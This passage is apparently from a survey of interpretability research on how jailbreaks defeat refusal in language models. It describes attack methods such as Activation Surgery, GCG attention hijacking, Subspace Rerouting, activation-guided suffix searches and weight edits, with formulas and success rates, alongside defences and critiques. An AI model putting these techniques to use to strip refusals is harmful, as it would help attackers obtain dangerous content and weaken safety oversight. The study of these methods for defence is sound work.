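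where ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number, and *m* contains a 1 for each number to replace and a 0 for the others. The setting γ controls how much of the original value remains. As an invented example, take *h* = (8, 1, 3), a twin of (2, 2, 3) and a threshold of 3. Only the first number differs by enough, so the result is (2, 1, 3) when γ = 0 and (5, 1, 3) when γ = 0.5. The model computes the next layer from the altered activation, and the method then compares and replaces again.

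Directional ablation removes the same direction for every request, while Activation Surgery chooses different activation values for each request and layer. Activation Surgery also changes less of the run, since it doesn't edit activations at earlier tokens or at the tokens of the reply. This brief change can still affect the whole answer, which fits the evidence that much of safety training works through the first few tokens of the reply.

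The two activations differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, which limits the method. The model tends to answer the twin's question and write the kind limerick if the attacker replaces too many numbers, and it refuses if the attacker replaces too few. Jenny and colleagues found a range of settings in between that produced relevant answers, but the range differed between models.

They also defined success more strictly than most jailbreak studies, counting only "actionable" answers and excluding refusals and answers to some other question. They ran Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, on each of the 520 AdvBench requests with 32 combinations of settings. GPT-4.1 discarded the refusals and unrelated answers, but it often accepted vague ones, so a language model then ranked the remaining replies by comparing them in pairs. The researchers read the top three for each request and counted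 the attack as successful if at least one was actionable.

By this standard, Activation Surgery succeeded on 32.8% of requests, compared with 7.1% without an attack. The rate was 39.8% for cyberattacks, 27.9% for misinformation and discrimination, and 24.1% for weapons and violence. When Jenny and colleagues tried up to three twins for each cyberattack request, the success rate rose to 69.1%. They found that the method also worked on Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, but they give detailed results only for Llama 4.

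The attack had 32 attempts at each request and the unmodified model had one, so the extra attempts may account for some of the gain. The 32.8% also cannot be compared with the 60% to 80% that weight orthogonalisation reached without a system prompt, because the models, requests and judges were all different. Jenny and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly. The weight edit is more convenient for someone who wants answers to many requests, because Activation Surgery needs a handwritten twin for each request, and trying all the settings took almost ten minutes per pair.

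Activation Surgery leaves fewer traces. A company that runs an open-weight model could detect an edited copy by comparing its weights with the published ones, and could search its logs for suspicious prompts. Neither check would reveal an attacker who has access to the software that runs the model and changes only the activations. Jenny and colleagues therefore recommend that operators also verify the computation, for example by checking activations for signs of tampering.

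## 2024 to 2026: what jailbreak prompts do inside the model

Removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing, but this does not show that jailbreak prompts work the same way. A role-play story, a request disguised as code and a GCG suffix have little in common as text, but they might all weaken the same internal signal, or each might interfere with refusal at a different point. If they share a mechanism, a single defence could stop many attacks, including new ones.

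Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to study what jailbreak prompts do inside a model. In correlational studies, they record activations during successful and failed attacks and look for differences, but these may be side effects rather than the reason an attack works. In interventions, they change some activations or block a connection and check whether the reply changes. If it does, that is better evidence that the altered part matters.

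### Suffixes and the refusal direction

In an early comparison in 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied a single GCG suffix that jailbroke Qwen 1.8B Chat on many requests. They recorded the model's activations on harmful requests with no suffix, with a random suffix, and with the adversarial suffix. The refusal direction was strongly present in the first two cases. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level found on harmless requests.

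They then examined the attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction. At the end of the prompt, these heads attended less to the request and more to the suffix. A head's attention weights over all earlier tokens add up to 1, so a suffix can gain attention only if other text loses it. The result suggests that the heads failed to produce the refusal signal because they attended too little to the request. However, this is a correlation, observed with one suffix on a very small model.

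### Attention hijacking

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested this idea with 1,200 GCG suffixes and several interventions. They worked mainly on Gemma 2 2B and repeated the most important tests on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. They optimised each suffix for a single request and then tried it on 741 requests. They call the share of requests that a suffix jailbreaks its universality. Most of the Gemma suffixes jailbroke more than 2% of the requests, and the best jailbroke between 20% and 60%.

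To find out where a suffix acts, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later group of tokens at a time. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention to the template tokens just before the reply, but few failed when they blocked attention to the reply's opening words. The template tokens seem to do more than help produce the agreeable opening that GCG optimises a suffix for. When the researchers supplied that opening themselves, blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

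They also ran the reverse test on 300 failed attacks, each paired with a successful attack on the same request. They copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. These two interventions are good evidence that GCG suffixes work largely through a few tokens at the end of the prompt.

To measure how strongly the suffix influences those tokens, let $y_i$ be the vector that a layer's attention heads carry from token *i* to the last template token, and let *Y* be the sum of these vectors over all tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens *T* is

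$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\big)^\top Y}{Y^\top Y}$$

A group's dominance is its share of the total, counting only the part of its contribution that points in the same direction as the total. Suppose the request contributes (1, 0), the suffix contributes (3, 3), and nothing else contributes. The total is (4, 3), so the request has a dominance of 4/25, or 0.16, and the suffix has a dominance of 21/25, or 0.84. A group can have high dominance because the heads attend to it strongly or because its tokens have large vectors.

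On 30 harmful requests, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including random characters, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. In some layers, almost all of the attention output came from the suffix rather than the request. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

More universal suffixes also tended to hijack more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance at layer 20 was 0.55, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The pattern also appeared among prompts that the model refused, so strong hijacking is not just a by-product of a successful attack. But much of the variation in universality remains unexplained.

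To strengthen the hijacking, the researchers made GCG favour suffixes that drew more attention from the template tokens. To weaken it, they took the 1% of connections from the user's text to the template tokens with the highest attention weights and cut their contributions to a tenth. The second method can be applied without knowing which part of the prompt is the suffix.

| Model | Average universality, ordinary GCG | Average universality, stronger hijacking | ASR of existing GCG prompts | ASR with hijacking reduced |
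|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Reducing the hijacking cut the attack success rate by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4, although the paper's text gives the upper figure as 10. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. Increasing the hijacking helped much less on Qwen, where ordinary suffixes were already fairly universal.

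Together, the interventions make hijacking a convincing explanation of how GCG works on small models, but it may not explain other jailbreaks. The hand-written prompt in the comparison had much lower dominance, and Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test whether attacks such as PAIR or Crescendo depend on the same path.

### Evidence for a common mechanism

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) compared a wider range of prompts on Vicuna 13B, using 24 types of jailbreak, most from Wei and colleagues' collection, and 352 harmful requests. For each type, they subtracted the model's average activation on the plain requests from its average on the same requests with the jailbreak added. The resulting "jailbreak vector" describes how that type of prompt changes the activations. Among the 12 types they studied most closely, the vectors mostly had cosine similarities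 of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, even when the prompts looked very different.

Ball and colleagues subtracted one type's vector while the model answered prompts of another type. They tried every combination of the 12 vectors and 12 types, with 20 previously successful prompts of each type. Eleven of the vectors each reduced the average ASR across all types to below 5%. For example, subtracting the vector for a prompt that forbids apologies also stopped nearly all the role-play prompts. The least effective vector, from prompts that ask for a Wikipedia article, left an average ASR of 13%. The model still answered harmless questions with the vectors subtracted, although some of its refusals became repetitive.

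With a random vector of the same length, the average ASR was still 79%, so disturbing the activations was not enough. Ball and colleagues also tested a vector from Italian translations, which almost never jailbreak Vicuna. They expected it to behave like random noise, but it cut the average ASR to 38%. So some of the effect seems to come from something that even unsuccessful rewordings share, such as making the prompt look less like a plain question.

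The experiment also doesn't show where in the model the attacks act. Subtracting a jailbreak vector might restore refusal at a late stage that all the attacks affect, even if they affect it through different mechanisms.

Ball and colleagues examined whether different jailbreaks might all work by making a request look less harmful to the model. They compared activations on harmful and harmless questions to find a harmfulness direction, then measured its cosine similarity with the activations at the end of each prompt. The similarity averaged 0.55 for plain harmful requests and was much lower for most successful jailbreaks.

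There were exceptions. Prompts with the vowels removed or letters replaced by symbols scored very low on harmfulness but succeeded less than 20% of the time, perhaps because Vicuna often could not read them. Some requests for a Wikipedia article or a reply in JSON, a data format, succeeded despite scoring fairly high on harmfulness, which suggests that hiding the harm is not the only way to get an answer. This part of the study is correlational.

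### Evidence for several mechanisms

If successful jailbreaks left a common trace in the model, a probe trained on some of them should recognise the others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), using 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion weights and trained probes to predict, from the activation at the prompt's last token, whether an attempt would succeed.

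When the training and test data contained the same jailbreak methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and often worse than guessing. The probes did better on Ministral 8B, which the paper describes as having no explicit safety fine-tuning.

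Kirch and colleagues conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, but there is another possible explanation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so a probe could do fairly well by learning to recognise which method had produced a prompt. That would not help with a method it had never seen, even if every attack worked the same way inside the model. The researchers also acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

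The researchers used the probes to push activations towards predicted success or failure on 100 plain harmful requests. Pushing towards success nearly doubled the attack success rate. Pushing towards failure reduced compliance about as well as a simple round of safety fine-tuning on the same data. Probes made from small neural networks had larger effects than linear ones, which suggests that a single direction does not capture everything relevant. These results show that the probes found something that affects compliance, but not that each attack method uses a different part of it.

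The two studies are compatible. Ball and colleagues show that one change can block many jailbreaks, and Kirch and colleagues show that what predicts success for some methods often fails to predict it for others. Both results would make sense if jailbreaks affect the model's computation in different ways but all end up weakening refusal.

### Harmfulness without refusal

Refusing a request takes at least two steps. The model has to represent the request as harmful, and that representation has to lead to a refusal. An attack could interfere with either step, which is one reason to expect jailbreaks to work in different ways.

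Some early evidence came from the 2023 work on representation engineering. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) reports that in that work, the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues point out that the test covered Vicuna and only two types of jailbreak.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used interventions to separate harmfulness from refusal in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the template tokens after it. Adding either direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so they added a question about whether the request would cause harm to tell the two apart. The model should answer yes if it now represents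 the request as harmful, but should still tend to answer no if it has only been pushed towards refusing.

When a model is asked for a pancake recipe, adding the harmfulness direction tends to make it answer that pancakes would cause harm. Adding the refusal direction may make it decline, but does not change its judgement of pancakes in the same way. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely in place. A model can therefore comply with a request that it still represents as harmful.

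This also partly answers whether a jailbroken model fails to detect harm or detects it and fails to refuse, which Wei and colleagues could not settle from replies alone. Both seem to happen. Ifebi and colleagues tested ordinary translation and three other disguises in 18 languages, on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Ordinary translation often leaves the harm detectable but the refusal signal too weak. Writing the translation in a different alphabet seems to cause an earlier failure, in which the representation of harm itself breaks down.

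For example, Llama 3.1 8B refused only 1% of harmful requests in Korean written with Latin letters. The same treatment was far less effective for languages that already use the Latin alphabet, and French had an ASR of 0%. Translating only the few words that made an English request harmful gave more consistent results across languages, with an ASR of 82% for Yoruba and 85% for Zulu. Ifebi and colleagues attribute this to a third failure, in how the model identifies the language.

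The evidence for these three routes is mostly correlational. The attack success rates also include any coherent reply that is not a refusal, so some apparent successes may come from a model that misunderstood the request.

### Which attention heads change

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied individual attention heads in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to see how a harm signal can survive a jailbreak. They started from the refusal direction in a middle layer and worked backwards through the weights to estimate how much each earlier head contributed to it. They then compared these contributions on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successful jailbreaks.

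The jailbreaks included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot prompts. Yin and colleagues started with about 10,000 attempts and kept only those where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version. That left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3, so the results describe only the small minority of attacks that succeeded.

In these pairs, the text of the attack itself made some heads that respond to harmful requests much less active. Yin and colleagues call these adversarially compromised heads and found them mostly in early layers. The same text made other heads, mostly in middle layers, even more active than they were for the plain request. The paper calls these safety-aligned heads.

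Yin and colleagues then intervened on both groups. Suppressing eight of the compromised heads raised the ASR on requests the model normally refused from 0% to more than 95%. Removing the safety-aligned heads substantially weakened the harm signal in the middle layers. The first result shows that suppressing a few heads is enough to prevent refusal. As they acknowledge, it doesn't show that real jailbreaks depend only on those heads, because other changes might also be enough.

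*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) covers more kinds of attack, with seven jailbreak strategies tested on five models. It reports that jailbreaks generally strengthen the components that favour agreement and weaken those that favour refusal. An earlier version of the study, *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), gives detailed figures for Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion weights.

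They scored each component by how directly it pushes the model towards a refusing word rather than an agreeing one. If $a_c$ is the vector that component *c* adds to the residual stream, and $W_v$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of token *v*, the refusal score for Llama 2 7B is

$$\mathrm{rs}_c = a_c^\top W_{\text{Sorry}} - a_c^\top W_{\text{Sure}}$$

A component that adds 3 to the logit of "Sorry" and 1 to that of "Sure" scores 2. One head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal, and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The table shows how active each head was under each attack. A value of 1 is the refusal head's activity on plain harmful requests, or the agreement head's activity on harmless requests.

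| Input to Llama 2 7B | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (code completion) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

These figures vary more than the general pattern suggests. GCG and PAIR activated the agreement head almost fully but left the refusal head at full strength. GPTFuzzer weakened the refusal head but barely activated the agreement head. DeepInception activated the agreement head and weakened the refusal head, which made its prompts look much like harmless ones. Each attack's effects also varied by model. On Vicuna 7B, for instance, ReNeLLM left the refusal head at full strength.

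He and colleagues also trained probes to classify prompts as safe or harmful at each layer. On Llama 2 7B, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in the early layers. They classified AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful in the later layers, but DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts as safe through the last layer. Across prompts, the change in the two heads' activity correlated with how safe the probe rated the prompt, with coefficients from 0.64 to 0.79 on the five models. Some correlation is expected because the heads write to the same residual stream that the probes read. The study reports no intervention on these heads in its main experiments, so it does not establish that they cause the jailbreaks to succeed.

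Some replies also changed partway through. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was active at first and the model began to apologise, but the head's activity then faded and the model answered. A researcher who measured only at the first token would have counted this as a failed attack.

Both groups studied Llama 2 7B, but Yin and colleagues found the important heads in early layers, while He and colleagues found them in late ones. The difference probably comes from their methods. He and colleagues scored each head only on what it adds directly to the final choice of word. Yin and colleagues traced contributions backwards, which can also identify early heads that produce information used by later layers. The early heads may help to build the refusal signal and the late ones may turn it into words, but neither study tested the whole chain.

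### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Averages over many prompts can hide why a particular one works. Kumar and Ahuja therefore developed LOCA, which takes a single successful jailbreak and looks for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse it. It compares the jailbreak with the original request, which the model refused.

LOCA works with the features that sparse autoencoders find in activations. It changes one feature at one token at a time, giving it the value it had on the original request. Trying every feature at every token would take too long, so LOCA estimates the effect of each change. Let $p_o$ and $p_j$ be the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the original request and the jailbreak. If $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token *i*, $h_i^{o}$ the matching activation from the original and *v* the feature's direction, the estimate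 is

$$\big[\nabla_{h_i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_o \,\|\, p_j)^\top v\big]\;\big[(h_i^{o} - h_i)^\top v\big]$$

The first bracket measures how quickly the gap between the two predictions changes along the feature's direction. The second measures how far the feature has to move. If they are −0.2 and 3, the change should reduce the gap by about 0.6. The searches for universal triggers and GCG suffixes use the same kind of straight-line estimate. LOCA makes the change with the best estimate, runs the rest of the model again and recalculates the estimates before choosing the next change.

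The two prompts usually have different lengths, so the method repeats or skips tokens of the original request until the lengths match. Other ways of matching the lengths gave similar results.

Kumar and Ahuja took their test prompts from Kirch and colleagues' collection. On Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA needed six to eight changes on average in the early layers to restore refusal. On Gemma 3 27B, one of the larger models in this line of research, it became reliable only from about layer 36, where it needed about nine changes. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same task, chose all their changes at once and averaged the estimates over tokens. They usually failed even after 20 changes. On Gemma 2 2B, LOCA also performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja made it choose all its changes at once, with or without averaging part of the estimate over tokens.

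In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request. In the middle layers, more of its changes were to punctuation and to the template tokens after the request. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that GCG acts through the template tokens, and suggests that information relevant to refusal gathers in those tokens for other jailbreaks too.

In one example, an AutoDAN prompt used a fictional "developer mode" to ask how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes in layer 11 were enough to make Llama refuse: strengthening a feature that is active on harmful requests and weakening one that is active on harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the prompt had hidden the harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming work.

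The same jailbreak was harder to explain at layer 3, where LOCA needed five changes. Most of them weakened features linked to harmless text, but the last made the model refuse by strengthening a feature that seemed to represent harmless questions. The researchers suspect they mislabeled this feature. Labels are based on the texts that activate a feature most, so they can be wrong or incomplete.

LOCA provides evidence from intervention, but it mostly identifies a refusal by checking whether the first token matches the one that opened the original refusal. That token could be "I", which can also begin an answer, and Kumar and Ahuja describe cases where this check fails. The changes LOCA finds are enough to restore refusal, but they may not be the changes that made the jailbreak work, and another small set might also restore refusal.

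### Long reasoning and the refusal signal

Most of these experiments used models that answer immediately. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that helps them work through a problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that this step can make models less safe, although it could also make them safer by giving them more time to recognise a harmful request.

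The attack places a harmful request after a long stretch of harmless puzzle-solving. It succeeded on 94% to 100% of HarmBench requests across four commercial reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The paper proposes that the harmless reasoning weakens the refusal signal because the model's attention to the harmful words falls as the surrounding text grows.

Suppose, for example, that a request has 20 tokens and an attention head gives each of them ten times as much attention as any other token. With 100 other tokens in the context, the request receives 67% of the head's attention. With 10,000, it receives 2%. This dilution is not inevitable, since a head can learn to favour relevant tokens by a much larger factor, and models often find one sentence in a very long document.

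The evidence for dilution comes from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight reasoning model. As the harmless reasoning grew longer, the refusal signal and the attention to the harmful tokens both weakened, but this is only a correlation. The researchers also disabled selected attention heads, and the model refused less often. This shows that those heads contribute to refusal, but not that the attack works by reducing attention to the request. A more direct test would restore that attention during an attack and check whether the model refused again.

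It is also uncertain whether the explanation applies to the commercial models, because outside researchers cannot record their activations. Besides changing the length of the text, the attack gives the model a harmless task and prompts it for a final answer. Those features could make following instructions conflict with refusing, as in earlier jailbreaks, even if the model still represents the request as harmful.

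## 2025 and 2026: prompts optimised against internal states

By 2025 researchers could measure refusal inside an open-weight model, and some began to build attacks around that measurement. Like GCG, these attacks change only the text of the prompt and search for a suffix by swapping tokens. GCG scores each candidate suffix by the probability of an agreeable opening, such as "Sure, here is a rude limerick". The newer attacks use a distance between activations instead, favouring suffixes that make the activations on a harmful request resemble those on harmless ones.

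The attacker therefore doesn't have to guess how a compliant reply will begin. But the score doesn't depend on the reply, so a search can reach its target while the model still refuses or writes about something else. As with GCG, the search needs white-box access, but the finished suffix can be used without it.

### Subspace Rerouting

In March 2025 Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, proposed a general version of this idea called Subspace Rerouting (SSR). The attacker picks several places in the model, such as the last token's activation at layers 5, 10 and 14, and a target region for each. If $e_k$ is the activation at the *k*th place, $E_k$ the target region there and $d_k$ a measure of how far the activation is from the region, the loss for a suffix *s* is

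$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, d_k\big(e_k, E_k\big)$$

where the α's set how much each place counts. The places must be at the suffix or after it, because a token in a transformer cannot affect the tokens before it. The search then works like GCG, except that each run of the model can stop at the last layer in the loss.

Winninger and colleagues tried three ways of defining the target. The first uses probes. They took 60 harmful requests from AdvBench and rewrote each as a similar harmless one, changing "hacking into" a government database to "securing" it, for example. They trained a probe at each layer to tell the two kinds apart. On Llama 3.2 1B, the probes were more than 95% accurate from the third layer on. If $p_k$ is the probability that the probe at the *k*th place gives to "harmful", the loss is

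$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{probe}} = -\sum_k \alpha_k \log\big(1 - p_k(e_k)\big)$$

When a suffix lowers one probe's estimate from 0.9 to 0.1, that probe's term falls from 2.3 to 0.1.

The steering version uses the refusal direction $\hat r$ instead. Let $e_k^*$ be the activation for the original request. The main part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{steer}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \Big|(1 + a_k)\,\hat r_k^\top e_k^* - \hat r_k^\top e_k\Big|^2$$

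With $a_k = -1$, the search is designed to remove the refusal component, as directional ablation does. With $a_k = -3$, it is designed to reverse the component and double its size, so an original value of 2 gives a target of −4. A second term holds the rest of the activation steady, but it made little difference.

The third version targets attention heads that seem to matter for refusal. Winninger and colleagues first rewarded suffixes that drew these heads' attention away from the request, an effect other researchers call attention hijacking. They had slightly more success with a loss that shrinks the heads' output, and used it for their main results.

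They tested all three on models with 1 to 3 billion weights and compared them with nanoGCG, an improved public version of GCG. A language model judged the replies after a filter removed obvious refusals, and the researchers checked ambiguous cases by hand. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), with search times for the probe version and nanoGCG.

| Model | Probe | Steering | Attention | nanoGCG | No attack |
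|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91%, 0.1 min | 95% | 94% | 85%, 35 min | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88%, 0.3 min | 53% | 14% | 6%, 94 min | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80%, 1 min | 40% | 28% | 0%, 117 min | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84%, 4 min | 54% | 34% | 53%, 54 min | 0% |

The paper's headline range of 80% to 95% is based on the best version for each model. The attention results are weaker than they look, because the attack had several attempts on Llama and Gemma. On Qwen, targeting randomly chosen heads worked about as well as targeting the supposed safety heads.

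The probe version was 13 to 350 times faster than nanoGCG, not counting about 15 minutes to train the probes once for each model. One of the paper's tables seems to list nanoGCG's times in seconds under a heading that says minutes, which makes the gap look 60 times larger. Running only part of the model cannot explain most of the gain, since even the attacks that stopped earliest ran a third of it, so the search must also have needed far fewer candidates. A three-token suffix was sometimes enough on Llama 3.2 1B, while the nanoGCG suffixes had 25 to 35 tokens.

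The gap between the probe and steering versions is odd, because the probes had learned almost the same direction as the difference in means. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor steering loss. One possible reason is that the probe loss levels off once the probe is confident, whereas the steering loss has a specific target value, so it penalises a suffix that overshoots.

### Why one layer was not enough

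The attack's success depended on which layers it targeted. With a three-token suffix on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, Winninger and colleagues first targeted only layer 5. The probe at that layer switched its classification to harmless every time, but the activations shifted back in the following layers and the model always refused. Targeting layers 5 and 14 succeeded in 54% of attempts, and adding layer 10 raised this to 100%.

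Part of the explanation may be that the refusal direction changes from layer to layer in the first part of a model and becomes stable about two thirds of the way through. If a suffix moves the activations away from refusal at layer 10, some of that shift therefore carries over to layer 14. A change in the early layers doesn't carry over in this way, and later layers can still recover the harm signal from other tokens.

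Winninger and colleagues also compared suffixes with direct steering at the same four layers. The activations began to move back towards refusal after each direct intervention, but with the suffixes they stayed on the harmless side throughout, even at layers the search had not targeted. Direct steering also left the activations less like those of normal inputs, especially in the later layers. The researchers suggest that the model corrects activations that no real prompt would produce. However, the comparison used only suffixes that had already succeeded, which makes the suffixes look more reliable than an average search result.

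### Reaching the target without getting an answer

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may include more than harmfulness. Cybersecurity requests make up 46% of AdvBench, and Winninger and colleagues found that their probes and refusal directions were biased towards programming. When they attacked requests about bombs, many suffixes led the model to write Python code with a class named "Bomb". Llama also answered nearly all such requests with recipes for cakes with an "explosion" of flavour. The activations had moved to the harmless side because the model had interpreted the request as harmless.

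Longer suffixes made this worse by changing the meaning of the whole prompt. Lower loss also did not guarantee a better attack. In one 16-second run that produced 160 suffixes, 92 succeeded, but the suffix with the lowest loss, 0.076, failed completely. The best-scoring reply came from a suffix with a loss of 0.11. An attacker therefore still has to test many suffixes, using the model's replies as a final check.

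In a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tested how far a suffix can replace a steering vector. The method, ActGCG, first adds the vector to the model's activations at a few fixed tokens between the request and the reply, and records the resulting activations at four layers. It then searches for a suffix that produces the same activations at those tokens without adding the vector, by minimising the squared difference.

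Akar tried this with a vector that makes a model answer in German and with one that suppresses refusal. The German suffixes reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly and worked on new prompts and other models. The anti-refusal suffixes usually prevented refusal phrases, but they succeeded only partially under HarmBench's classifier, which detects harmful content. The German result suggests that the search was not the main problem. Any reply in German counts as a success, but a jailbreak must also preserve the content of the original request.

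Akar also ran a different classifier on Winninger and colleagues' saved outputs and got substantially lower success rates than they had reported. Akar attributes the gap to the choice of judge. Without human labels for the same outputs, it isn't clear which judge was more accurate, but the 80% to 95% range is best treated as an upper estimate.

### Activation-Guided GCG

In July 2026 Cakar and colleagues ran a more direct comparison between the two kinds of objective. Their Activation-Guided GCG keeps GCG's search and replaces only the loss. They took Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction for Llama 2 7B Chat, from the last token at layer 14, and measured each activation's component along it. Four of the five objectives minimise the square of this number, which pushes it towards zero. They differ in where they measure it:

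- Single uses the last token at layer 14.
- Layer averages over all tokens at layer 14.
- Token averages over all layers at the last token.
- All averages over every layer and every token.

The fifth, Negative, uses the same site as Single but minimises the number itself, so the search tries to push it below zero.

In an invented example, a model has two layers and two tokens. At the chosen layer, the values are 1 for the first token and 3 for the last. At the other layer, they are 0 and 2. Single gives 9, Layer gives (1 + 9)/2 = 5, Token gives (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5 and All gives (1 + 9 + 0 + 4)/4 = 3.5. A suffix that reduced only the 3, bringing it to 0, would lower Single to 0, but Token and All would still include the 2.

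Cakar and colleagues ran each search for 200 steps on AdvBench requests, tested the resulting suffix on other harmful requests, and scored the replies in three ways.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Negative | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Single | 84% | 6% | 4% |
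| All | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Directional ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |

By the first measure, All did clearly better than GCG and came close to ablation. Cakar and colleagues infer that refusal is spread across the model rather than located at one site. Another explanation they offer is that a loss with more terms gives the search a richer gradient to follow.

The table only weakly supports the first explanation. If refusal were spread over layers and tokens, extending the objective in either direction should have helped, but Layer and Token both did worse than Single. The vector from layer 14 may also be a poor measure of refusal at other layers, since the direction changes through the early part of a model. A suffix also cannot change the activations of the request before it, so in Layer and All the request tokens add a constant, and the search can improve its score only at the suffix and template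 tokens. It could do so partly by choosing suffix tokens that have little refusal component themselves, whether or not this affects the reply.

The other two columns matter more for an attacker. HarmBench's classifier found harmful content in 1% of the replies obtained with All and 4% of those obtained with Single, rates too low to rank the two. Ablating the direction reached 62% on the same test, so the direction does control refusal in this model, and the model can produce the harmful answers. The suffixes lowered the signal enough to change how the model opened its replies, but a classifier rarely judged those replies harmful.

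### The front-door attack

In *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the content of a request from the model's reaction to it, which biased probes fail to do. Their attack needs white-box access and edits the model's weights instead of the prompt.

The name comes from a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed to estimate a cause's effect when a hidden factor influences both the cause and the outcome. It requires a third quantity that carries the whole effect and that the hidden factor does not touch. Zhou and colleagues treat the model's activation *a* as the cause, the reply *y* as the outcome and the safety mechanism as the hidden factor. The content of the task, *s*, carries the effect:

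$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_{a'} P(y \mid a', s)\, P(a')$$

The expression *do*(*a*) means setting the activation from outside. The inner sum averages over other activations *a'*, so the safety mechanism's influence on any one of them should cancel out.

Nobody could compute this sum for a language model, and the attack does not try. Zhou and colleagues pair harmful requests that a model refuses with jailbroken versions that it answers. The two versions ask for the same thing, so sparse autoencoder features that stay the same should represent the task, and features that change should represent the defence. They turn the defence-related features into a direction *d* of length 1 and edit an output matrix *W*:

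$$W' = W - W d\,d^\top$$

This gives $W'd = 0$, so the input's component along $d$ doesn't affect the matrix's output. Arditi and colleagues' edit instead stops matrices from adding the refusal direction to the residual stream.

Zhou and colleagues report an average ASR of 99.5% on HarmBench for four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, compared with 38.2% for Arditi and colleagues' weight edit and 47.7% for GCG. Matched pairs alone raised the weight edit's average from 38.2% to 48.5%, sparse autoencoders alone raised it to 60.5%, and the two together raised it to 99.5%. The edited model takes 2.4 seconds per request, excluding the work of finding the features.

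The comparison with the earlier edit may be unfair, because the figure listed for it on Llama 2 7B matches Arditi and colleagues' result with the default system prompt, and the edit did far better without that prompt. The results also provide little evidence for the causal theory. Zhou and colleagues treat *s* as fully determined by *a*, which means most combinations of *a'* and *s* in the formula can never occur. They describe this step as a conceptual approximation. The experiments support their way of choosing a direction, which could work just as well without the front-door argument.

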